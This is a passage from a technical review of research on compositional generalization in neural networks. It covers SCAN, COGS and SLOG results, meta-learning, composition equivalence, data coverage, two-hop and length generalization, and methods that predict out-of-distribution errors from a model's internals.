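| Random | A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Length | Answers of 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Longer commands with "turn left", which appeared only alone in training | 90.3% |
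| "Jump" | Longer commands with "jump", which appeared only alone in training | 1.2% |

Although the last two tests look alike, the networks had much more useful evidence about "turn left" than about "jump". The action LTURN also appeared in the answers to commands such as "walk left", while JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". A network with a general rule for "twice" wouldn't have needed longer "jump" commands in its training data, but accuracy rose to 38.3% when Lake and Baroni added eight of them and to 88.4% when they added 32.

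Even the success with "turn left" had odd gaps. One network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else.

The length test measures more than length, because the 22-action limit on training removes every command of the form "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) notes that about 80% of the test commands contain this missing pattern. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) introduced tests in which only the arrangement of familiar words was new, as in "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), networks generalized considerably better on these tests, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018)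 argued more broadly that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization.

On COGS, networks got 96 to 99% of ordinary test sentences right but averaged only 16 to 35% on the withheld combinations. COGS tests 21 kinds of combination, and 18 of them put a familiar word into a familiar structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares these to filling in fixed templates. The other three require a new structure, and accuracy on all three was close to zero. For example, training included "Noah ate the cake on the plate" but no sentence like "The cake on the table burned", where "on the table" is part of the subject. Giving the networks 100 examples of each new word instead of one helped only with the template cases.

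Some of the low scores came from the format of the formulas, in which *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details that strongly affect performance.

### How the scores rose

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) solved nearly all of SCAN without training a network on it. One prompt gives a language model eight examples of splitting a command into parts, and another gives it 14 examples of translating the parts. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first translates "look right", then "look around right", then "look around right thrice", and finally "walk twice". Each answer is added to the prompt for the next step. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) gives the accuracy as 99.7%, compared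 with 16% for chain-of-thought prompting.

This is a real success, but SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, and people wrote the examples that show where to split a command. The model only had to apply their method of decomposition. Similarly, a system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reached 99.59% on SCAN after training only on random grammars, but it was given a specification of SCAN's grammar. Other near-perfect scores came from extra training data or from special designs that, according to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), nobody had shown to work beyond such benchmarks.

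Ordinary fine-tuning still leaves large gaps. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two open language models on example answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward them based on their complete answers. The table gives the models' accuracy before and after reinforcement learning with the better of two reward schemes.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0%, then 71.5% | 78.1%, then 79.1% |
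| SCAN, length | 11.9%, then 23.4% | 18.4%, then 22.7% |
| COGS | 81.1%, then 83.9% | 82.1%, then 83.2% |

About 20% of the test commands don't contain the missing pattern, and the length scores are close to that share. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. When each model had ten attempts at each command in the length test, at least one attempt was correct for about 24% of commands, with or without reinforcement learning. On two other benchmarks, wrong answers from models without reinforcement learning contained more sequences common in the training data than wrong answers from models with it. Both models date from 2024 and are small, so we can't infer from these scores what the strongest current models can do.

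SLOG, a successor to COGS, has 17 kinds of new sentence structure. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) compares two language models' 2023 scores with those of a new hybrid system. In the hybrid, a language model helps assign a grammatical type to each word, and a fixed program combines the types using built-in rules.

| Structure | T5 | LLaMA | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
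| Phrases such as "on the table", nested 3 deep | 93.1% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| The same, nested 5 to 12 deep | 16.6% | 20.6% | 97.8% |
| Centre-embedded clauses, 5 to 12 deep | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| A relative clause attached to the subject | 0.2% | 29.5% | 52.0% |
| All 17 kinds | 40.6% | 40.1% | 90.7% |

The hybrid is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn would have recommended, because a symbolic program does the combining. But its 26 types cover only the sentences in COGS and SLOG, and it still fails when the network assigns the wrong type.

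An average score on one kind of structure can combine complete success on some questions with complete failure on others. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) describes a small network that scored 41.4% on questions with modified nouns. The network got all 414 questions of one sort right, including "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", where "who" replaces the subject. It got all 586 of the other sort wrong, including "What did a mouse award to a girl?", where the object has moved to the front from its usual place after the verb. Someone who knew only the average might wrongly expect the network to have about a 40% chance of answering any given question correctly.

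### A stream of small grammars

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed how the network was trained instead of its architecture. They used meta-learning, in which a network practises learning new tasks from a few examples. Their transformer trained on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each task, it received 14 examples and had to translate new instructions made from the same words. The meanings of the words changed from one task to the next, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing them.

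They tested 25 people and the network on a grammar that was not in the training set. Its rules include these:

| Instruction | Answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| dax | red | Each of four words stands for one colour |
| dax fep | red red red | "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | "Blicket" alternates two colours |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | "Kiki" reverses the order of what it joins |
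| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green | "Kiki" applies after "blicket" |

People answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4% when it sampled its answers. On answers longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%. In the most systematic of ten training runs, the network got everything right when it always chose its most probable answer.

The network matched people closely partly because, during training, Lake and Baroni replaced some correct answers with typical human errors, such as translating every word as a single colour, at roughly the rate people made them. The perfect score is therefore better evidence of what the network had learned about the grammar than the match with people is.

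A standard transformer got 99.27% of SCAN's "jump" commands wrong, while the same kind of network trained with a variant of the meta-learning method got 0.22% wrong. On the template cases in COGS, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. But the network failed every item in SCAN's length test and in the three structural tests in COGS. They attributed these failures to a lack of productivity, which they treat as largely separate from systematicity, and acknowledged that meta-learning alone doesn't prepare a network for tasks unlike those it has practised.

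### Errors within the same setup

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that the network isn't systematic even on the kind of task it was trained for. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 tasks with new grammars for validation. Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of these tasks used three function rules that had already appeared together in training, if you ignore which words stood for which functions. The network might therefore have memorized common sets of rules and used the examples only to work out which word went with which rule.

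They then ran the published network ten times on each question in these tasks. In the three worst tasks, it got 41%, 52% and 54% right. In the worst, it often confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The only example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", and its answer was six circles. Other examples showed that the word for "thrice" gives three, so the word for "twice" had to double them. A person reasoning systematically could work this out, or at least suspect that the two words had different meanings.

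Woydt and colleagues consider the kind of error more important than the number of errors. A model makes a systematic error when it consistently applies a wrong assumption, such as always grouping "red before blue twice" the wrong way. On another task, the network was mostly consistent but deviated on a question that closely resembled the others. We can't predict an isolated glitch like this from an underlying assumption, as we can a systematic error.

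Defenders of Lake and Baroni have a good reply. People also made errors on about a fifth of the questions, so perfect consistency is too high a standard for human-like behaviour. The three tasks are the worst of 200. Judging by its name, the network that Woydt and colleagues tested seems to have been the version trained to imitate human errors, and sampling ten answers would bring out some of those errors. The same kind of transformer without meta-learning also failed almost completely on "jump", so meta-learning clearly taught the network something general about new words.

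Woydt and colleagues could best reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted more than accurate behaviour, while Lake and Baroni tested only behaviour and didn't identify a mechanism that would guarantee it. Imitating human errors also doesn't explain every failure, since confusing "twice" with "thrice" isn't the same as translating each word as one colour.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Lake and Baroni showed that suitable training can make a standard network about as systematic as people on one family of tasks, which many critics had doubted. They didn't show that the network must behave this way, and the gaps that Woydt and colleagues found are a reason not to assume so. Woydt and colleagues leave open whether a different training method, or a network that checks its own answers, would close those gaps.

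### Different instructions, same function

All these tests count a combination as new if it was missing from the training data. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that this definition is too broad. Two different sequences of operations can compute the same function, so a network may already have learned the right answers for a missing sequence by training on an equivalent one.

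Two sequences of operations, F and F′, are composition equivalent on a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. One example uses three operations on strings. "Filter" keeps only the vowels, "mode" returns the most frequent letter (the alphabetically first one in a tie), and "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order.

| Order of operations | "banana" | "hello" |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, mode, sort | aaa, then a, then a | eo, then e, then e |
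| Mode, sort, filter | a, then a, then a | l, then l, then nothing |

The two orders give the same answer whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, as in "banana", but can give different answers otherwise, as in "hello". A network that has learned the first order can therefore answer many questions about the second without applying the operations in that order. The same kind of overlap explains why the small transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained gave right answers after wrong steps when two letter operations came in reverse order.

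To see what happens without such overlap, Pruthi and colleagues used six random substitution tables that each replace every letter with another. The six tables can be applied in 720 orders. Different orders almost always give different functions, and a check on 1,000 strings found no duplicates. The researchers trained small transformers on 576 of these orders and tested them on the other 144.

The models that gave direct answers did well on the training orders, even with new strings, but got 0% right on the new orders. The result was the same for shorter sequences, even those with just two tables. These models behaved like the speaker in Evans's example who memorized each sentence separately.

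The researchers added an operation that does nothing. "Table A, nothing, table B" and "nothing, table A, table B" look different but always give the same result. The direct-answer models then became nearly perfect on unseen sequences of the same length, but the test required no new function.

### From 0% to roughly 80%

In a second experiment, Pruthi and colleagues varied the overlap in finer steps, using sequences of six string operations that included filter, mode and sort. They grouped the sequences by how often the answers matched, and changed the share of test sequences for which the training data contained another sequence from the same group.

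| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct-answer models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

The researchers counted two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on at least 1% of 1,000 test strings, or if a chain of such matches connected them. When they required 95% agreement instead, the models got 84% right even when training included no equivalents by that definition, because many weaker matches remained. Partial overlap is therefore enough to help a network a great deal.

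This grouping also makes the result harder to interpret. Sequences in the same group tend to end with the same operations, so withholding a whole group from training may also withhold those endings. The substitution tables provide clearer evidence, because the researchers withheld orders at random and the score was still zero.

Models that wrote out the result of each operation did far better. They were nearly perfect on unseen sequences of the same length as those in training, even with substitution tables that had no equivalents. Each step required only one familiar operation, so the models could reuse what they had learned about it. They did well on other lengths only when these were close to the training length.

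A model can also write out its steps and still take a shortcut to the answer. On the string operations, step-by-step models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results. On the substitution tables, where there was no equivalent route to the answer, the final answer was right exactly as often as the complete written solution.

### Familiar operations in unfamiliar places

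Pruthi and colleagues found a second influence on the scores, which they call module coverage. It concerns whether each operation appears in the same positions, and next to the same other operations, in training as in the test. For positions, they calculate

D = (1/k) · Σ KL(test distribution at position j ‖ training distribution at position j),

where k is the length of the sequence, the sum runs over all k positions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is zero if every operation is equally common at each position in both sets. It grows if, for example, "sort" is rarely the first operation in training but often the first in the test.

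As D increased, accuracy fell steadily for both direct-answer and step-by-step models. Part of the drop occurred because stronger bias also left fewer distinct sequences in the training data. A control experiment with equally few sequences but no bias showed that the change in positions also contributed. A step-by-step model can therefore have learned every operation and still fail because one of them appears in an unusual position.

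The two influences can also interact. When the researchers added an operation that does nothing, some direct-answer models failed mainly on sequences that began with it. Training on an equivalent sequence didn't help if the network had trouble with an operation in a particular position.

### The same program written differently

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama3-8B, using LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks. The model had to predict what a program would output. LiveCodeBench contains several solutions to each problem, which may be written very differently but compute the same function.

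The researchers chose nine problems with six solutions each. They fine-tuned the model on four solutions to none, five or all nine of these problems, then tested it on the remaining solutions. The total amount of training data stayed constant. Accuracy on the selected problems rose substantially when the training data included other solutions to them. Without those solutions, fine-tuning on other programs helped only a little. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't remove the effect, so the model wasn't just recognizing the names.

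This experiment is less controlled than the others. The programs differed in length, structure and the libraries they used, and nobody knows exactly what Llama3-8B saw in its original training. Performance also improved on a few problems that had no known equivalents, so Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a test combination as new only if it computes a function that no training combination computes. Recognizing a familiar function in an unfamiliar program is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can work out what a program with a new function does. A model could score 80% on a benchmark whose test sequences were all withheld from training, even if none of them counted as new by this standard.

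Researchers can check whether two sequences of string operations are equivalent by running both on many inputs and comparing the results. They can't do the same for most requests to a language model, because they rarely know what was in its training data and often have no exact function to compare. A model may pass a test with unfamiliar wording because its training covered the same tasks, then fail when a user needs something its training didn't cover.

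## What makes learned parts recombine: coverage, scale and written steps

If we knew which conditions lead a network to learn reusable parts, we could sometimes predict how it would handle new combinations without examining its internals. Researchers have looked for these conditions in the training data, the size of the network, the arrangement of its layers and the use of written intermediate results.

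### A grid of colours and shapes

Suppose a network has to name the colour and the shape in a picture. Four colours and four shapes make 16 combinations, and the training pictures might show only eight of them:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | training | training | | |
| Blue | | training | training | |
| Green | | | training | training |
| Yellow | training | | | training |

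Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used grids like this to separate the effect of adding pictures from the effect of adding combinations. Networks trained on six of the nine combinations in a three-by-three grid were nearly perfect on those six. On the other three, they usually recognized one of the two features fairly well but not the other. With coloured handwritten digits, for example, accuracy in naming the digit dropped by around 78%.

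With four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy on new combinations still dropped by 60 to 80%. This was an extreme test, because each colour appeared with only one shape. If every square is red, a network can't learn from more red squares which of its two answers should depend on colour.

Adding combinations helped much more. Accuracy on the combinations left out of training reached 60 to 80% when training covered 25 to 75% of the grid, and exceeded 90% on most datasets when coverage was above 75%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best saved copy of each network.

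With high coverage, a picture's activations came close to the sum of a colour pattern and a shape pattern. Suppose a red square produces the activations (3, 4), a red circle (4, 8) and a blue circle (6, 7). Changing the circle to a square subtracts (1, 4), so a blue square should produce (5, 3), even if there were none in the training data. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the activations are exactly additive and the patterns sufficiently independent, training on two combinations for each colour and each shape is enough to learn to label all the others.

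But the networks developed this structure only after training on most of the grid. The proof therefore shows only how little data a network needs to learn new labels once it has this structure. Large pretrained vision models had part of the structure. With two combinations per value, the best of them labelled some features with over 90% accuracy but did much less well on others.

### Substituting one phrase for another

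Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define coverage more generally. Suppose Anna's mother is also Ben's wife, but the training data never name her. The data do show that Anna's mother and Ben's wife have the same birthplace. A learner could conclude that the two phrases are interchangeable. If it then learns where Ben's wife works, it can also infer where Anna's mother works.

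An input is covered if a learner can reach it from a training example through substitutions like this. Two phrases count as interchangeable if they give the same result in at least k contexts, where k is adjustable, and never give different results in the training data.

Coverage depends only on the data, so researchers can calculate it before they test a network. Chang and colleagues did this for small transformers that learned artificial two-step tasks with 50 symbols. The networks learned a new combination sooner and more reliably when more contexts supported the substitution. Accuracy on combinations outside the coverage stayed at chance, about one in 50. A rare combination of familiar parts can therefore be in-distribution by the usual definition and still have too little support.

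To cover every combination of familiar steps, the training set has to grow roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), where n is the number of symbols. For k = 2, the formula gives an exponent of 2.25, and the measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires nearly five times as much data. Increasing the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not change the exponent.

Substitution doesn't work when a question uses the same input twice. "Is Ben's wife older than Ben?" and "Is Anna's mother older than Anna?" are both about Clara, but they compare her with different people. On tasks with this structure, the networks fell short even when training included most of the possible combinations. After extremely long training one reached 96%, but it still represented the intermediate result separately for each value of the repeated input.

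These limits apply to a learner that can generalize only by substitution. Chang and colleagues used random tables to rule out other ways of generalizing that real tasks often allow, such as using the fact that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum, or applying the same operation in several places.

### When scale is enough

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) gave networks tasks with more regular structure. Each task combined a few modules from a fixed set, and the network had to calculate the result from an input and a description of the combination. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules in each combination, but the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly. Larger networks also did better on new combinations, although they had more capacity to memorize the ones they were trained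 on.

Redhardt and colleagues proved that an ordinary network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorizing the tasks separately would take exponentially many. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this general solution.

Scale worked only when the training tasks covered the modules well enough. Every module had to appear, and no group of modules could appear only with one another. Suppose squares and circles in the grid are always red or blue, while triangles and stars are always green or yellow. Each colour still appears with two shapes, but a network can use the shape to rule out half the colours and then get a green square wrong. Rare modules also hurt performance, but a few very common ones did not.

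This result is compatible with Uselis's, because Redhardt's networks improved with more kinds of task, while the extra pictures in Uselis's test only repeated combinations the networks had already seen.

A linear probe could read which modules a task used from the activations of networks that succeeded on new tasks. It could read much less from networks that failed, even if the input had listed the modules. The pattern was weaker in four image generators, tested with prompts such as one for a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt whose parts a probe could read. It is therefore a warning sign if a probe can't read the parts, but a probe's success is less reassuring, since Kobayashi's transformer had readable parts and still failed on new combinations.

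### Two-hop questions

To answer "In what year was Barack's wife born?" without writing out any steps, a model has to combine two facts: Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. Researchers call this a two-hop question. A model that has learned both facts can still fail to answer it.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained a transformer on 40,000 made-up facts and on two-hop questions that used only 95% of them. It soon answered all the training questions, but at most 9% of new questions about the same facts. After about 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of the new questions too, which is another case of grokking. On questions built from the remaining 5% of facts, it scored zero even after two million training steps.

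This failure comes from where the network stores facts. Its lower layers look up Barack's wife, and its upper layers then look up Michelle's birth year. The second lookup needs another copy of the fact in the upper layers, and training puts one there only if the fact has been the second step of a training question. The same kind of network did generalize to unfamiliar facts when it had to compare two people's ages, because it could look up both ages at once in the lower layers and needed only one copy of each.

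Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, confirmed that the second fact is the problem by varying the two facts separately:

| First fact appeared in two-hop training questions? | Second fact appeared in them? | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Succeeds after long training |
| No | Yes | Succeeds later |
| Yes | No | Fails |
| No | No | Fails |

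One remedy is to run the same layers more than once, so that a single copy of a fact can serve both steps. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared a four-layer transformer that ran twice with an ordinary eight-layer one. Only the looped network learned to combine unfamiliar facts. With extra loops, looped networks could also follow longer chains than those in training, though too many loops made the answers worse. However, *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that a basic looped transformer was still far from perfectly accurate, especially on unfamiliar facts.

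In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (January 2026), He, Zhang and colleagues asked what a looped network gains from grokking. When they added two-hop training questions that used every fact in both positions, the network learned in less than a third of the time and used the same internal route, through the linking person. When the added questions used the unfamiliar facts only in the second position, accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the network no longer found its answers through the linking person, which the accuracy curve alone would not have shown.

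The researchers then taught the networks 2,000 new facts. Networks that used the linking person could often combine a new fact with an old one straight away if the new fact came first. If it came second, they identified the right person but not the answer. So a mechanism that works for all the facts from the original training may not work for facts a model learns later.

Large language models have a similar but partial weakness. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including GPT-4o, that couldn't combine two invented facts from fine-tuning but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested later models on real facts, with questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop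 questions right, and Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Real facts appear in many contexts, so these scores probably overestimate how well the models would combine facts that appeared only once or twice in training.

### Longer inputs

The best-developed theory of how transformers handle inputs longer than any in training started as a conjecture about RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations suit transformers. The conjecture is that transformers handle longer inputs correctly on exactly the tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve.

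Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made this precise with a related language, C-RASP. Its programs count how many positions so far have some property, add or subtract the counts, and compare them. A program for bracket nesting needs only three steps:

1. At each position, count the opening and closing brackets so far.
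2. Mark the position if there are more closing brackets than opening ones.
3. At the end, answer "true" if there are no marks and the two totals are equal.

A single C-RASP program can handle brackets at any length, but none can add arbitrarily long numbers. When a transformer follows a C-RASP program, the amount of information it can pass from the first half of an input to the second grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This is enough for brackets, since a count of up to 1,000 fits into ten binary digits. But to add two numbers, the network needs every digit of the first when it reaches the second.

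Huang and colleagues proved their guarantee for an idealized learner, which fits every input up to half the maximum length perfectly while keeping the network nearly as simple as possible by a particular measure. If a C-RASP program can solve the task and the maximum length is large enough, the learner is also right on inputs up to that length.

The results of training came close to this prediction. The researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, the models handled longer strings in the 13 that had a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. One failure was on strings of a, b and e, where the task was to tell whether b was the last symbol other than e. People would find this easy at any length. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that transformers can in principle handle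 tasks outside C-RASP, but only if the network or its weights grow with the input, so training is unlikely to find a solution that works on longer inputs.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives explicit bounds for a restricted class of programs, but *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general. For a more limited version of the language, the necessary length can grow exponentially with program size. Transformers often learn to handle longer inputs from much shorter training inputs than these results suggest, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know of.

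The theorem also assumes that the learner sees the right answer for every short input, including "))((". The counting rule and the nesting rule both have C-RASP programs, so the theory doesn't predict which one a network will learn from Li's bracket data, and good coverage of short inputs is still necessary.

### Writing out the steps

When a model writes "Michelle" before giving its answer, the name becomes part of its input and the lower layers process it. Those layers can then look up her birth year just as they looked up Barack's wife, so the upper layers don't need their own copy of the fact. The model can then answer two familiar one-hop questions instead of an unfamiliar two-hop question.

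Writing out intermediate results also reduces the training data needed. In Chang and colleagues' three-hop task, doubling the number of symbols required about six times as much data when models answered directly and about 3.4 times as much when they wrote out the intermediate results. With written steps, the data needed for two-, three- and five-hop tasks grew at nearly the same rate, as we would expect if the models were learning single steps.

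Each step still has to be familiar in its context, which is why the step-by-step models that Pruthi and colleagues trained did worse when operations appeared in unusual positions. Writing out the steps also didn't fully solve the problem of repeated inputs. A model that has written "Clara" must still keep track of whether to compare her with Ben or with Anna, and Chang's models remained imperfect on tasks of this kind.

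A model also has to find the right steps. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt containing thousands of facts and asked them to compare two people's ages. The facts linked those two people only through two others. Guessing would score 33%. Gemini scored 29% when it answered directly and 11% when it wrote out its reasoning, mostly because it concluded that the question had no answer. A small transformer trained on the facts for a long time scored 99%. Both commercial models are now long out of date, but writing out the steps can't help any model that doesn't find the linking facts.

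Written steps also leave open how the model computes each one, as with the carries that Dalton could read but rarely control.

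## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from a model's internals

We can make some forecasts from a network's training data, its size and its use of written steps, without looking inside it. Studying its mechanism takes much more work, so it should give better forecasts to justify the effort. Two teams have directly tested whether a model's internals improve forecasts, one using language models and the other mainly using small networks trained on bracket tasks. Both found that the internals help, but they disagree about why.

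### Checking whether the usual mechanism is still at work

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) assume that a model that consistently gets a task right must have a systematic solution. Researchers who have found that solution on familiar inputs can check whether the model still uses it on an unfamiliar one. If the model doesn't, its answer is more likely to be wrong.

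Their main method is called counterfactual simulation. Suppose the task is to name the country a city is in:

1. Researchers collect questions that the model answers correctly. Using interchange interventions, they find the part of its activations that carries the country.
2. They give the model a new question, perhaps in an unfamiliar format, and note its answer, say "Peru".
3. They copy the country activations from that run into runs on several of the collected questions, which are about other cities.
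4. They count how often the model now answers "Peru". The share is the score for the new answer.

A high score means the country activations are enough to produce the answer, whatever else is in the prompt. The researchers don't need to know the right answer to the new question.

Value probing takes less compute because it avoids the repeated runs. Researchers train a simple classifier, using only the collected questions, to predict the country from the same activations. The score for a new question is the highest probability the classifier gives to any country. If the activations lie between the patterns for Peru and Chile, for example, the score is low.

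Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two older ones. One uses the probability the model gives its own answer, and the other trains a probe on examples of right and wrong answers. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

The experiments used five tasks, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and changed each task in two ways that left the right answers the same. The table shows one change per task. The probe in the table reads the activations at the end of the prompt.

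| Task | What changed | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price is between two limits | Currency symbol | 96%, then 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Find the name that appears only once | Chinese names | 98%, then 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Name a city's country | Language of the prompt | 90%, then 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
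| Answer multiple-choice questions | Extra option reading "The correct answer is A" | 65%, then 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Wording of the request | 97%, then 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and it raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was usually less accurate.

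Simulation's advantage over confidence was largest where the model did badly. In one version of the country task, the prompt began with two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and both its confidence and simulation predicted its errors with an AUC-ROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, its accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC-ROC for confidence fell to 0.74, while the AUC-ROC for simulation stayed at 0.93.

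### What the method requires and what it misses

Counterfactual simulation requires researchers to know beforehand which variables the model should compute and where it stores them. They also need questions the model answers correctly and, for the more accurate version, a way to pick out the answer from the model's text. The search that Huang and colleagues used assumes that the model stores each variable linearly. Unlike the older kind of probe, counterfactual simulation doesn't need examples of wrong answers, which can be rare.

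Partial knowledge of a model's internals can be enough to predict its behaviour. For the multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from algebra to law, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the answer. Simulation still predicted best when they added the misleading option, but on ordinary questions the model's confidence predicted slightly better.

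A variable can control a model's output and still be a poor predictor of whether that output is correct. When the researchers swapped some activations in early layers, the answer changed almost exactly as expected, but those activations were little help in predicting which answers were right. The model probably computes these variables easily whether or not it goes wrong later. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a similar problem with a probe that detected corrupted information in a prompt almost perfectly but couldn't predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

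Simulation also requires running the model on the new input, so it can help us decide whether to trust an answer, but it can't reveal problems with a kind of input nobody has tried.

A model can also be wrong while using its usual mechanism. Suppose a bracket network answers "true" whenever the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, and we have found the activations that carry this result. On "))((", which is unbalanced, they would still carry "true", and copying them into other runs would produce "true" there too. Counterfactual simulation would therefore give the wrong answer a high score. It can detect that a model has stopped using a mechanism, but not that the mechanism gives the wrong answer on a new kind of input.

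### Forecasting a network's rule from familiar inputs

Li and colleagues tried to predict how a network would handle unfamiliar input before it received any. Their 270 networks, which classified strings of brackets, had one to three layers and differed in random seed and strength of weight decay. They tested the networks on 1,000 strings like "))((", for which the counting rule gives "true" and the nesting rule correctly gives "false".

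The networks formed three clusters. One cluster followed the counting rule and included 66 networks that answered "true" to every string. Another followed the nesting rule, though usually approximately. Only 28 networks got at least 90% of the strings right, and three got them all right.

The third cluster contained 18 networks that returned "true" if the first symbol was an opening bracket. This heuristic is right on only 75% of familiar strings, so the networks must have used a better method on those and the heuristic only on unfamiliar ones.

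Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a leftover circuit. A network may learn the first-symbol rule early in training and later learn to override it on the training data without removing it. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unnecessary circuits. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay learned to count. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting also seemed to use the first-symbol rule earlier in training. Nobody has isolated such a circuit, so this is still a hypothesis. If it is right, a circuit with no visible effect on familiar inputs can determine what a network does on unfamiliar ones.

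To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at how its attention heads treated familiar strings. In "()))", the running total of opening minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1 and −2, so the last two positions break the nesting rule. Some heads clearly separate positions that break the rule from those that don't by giving one group more attention. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

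Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head got more than half of the unfamiliar strings right. But about a third of the networks that did this well had no such head, so its absence is weaker evidence of how a network will do on unfamiliar strings.

The researchers also studied 79 transformers that turned statements into questions and differed only in their random seeds. The models formed two clusters, one for the linear rule and one for the hierarchical rule. The feature that helped predict a model's rule was an attention head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Of the models with such a head, 76% favoured the hierarchical rule. This is only slightly better than guessing the hierarchical rule every time, because the reported figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models favoured it.

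Li and colleagues ran a stricter test on the bracket networks by fitting their predictors to some networks and applying them to others. The table gives the AUC-ROC for identifying the networks in the nesting cluster.

| Predictor | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
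| Number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already trained many networks with the same settings can therefore predict the rule without examining the network's internals. The internals help when the settings are new, although the predictions are then less accurate.

### Removing a pattern can strengthen the rule it predicts

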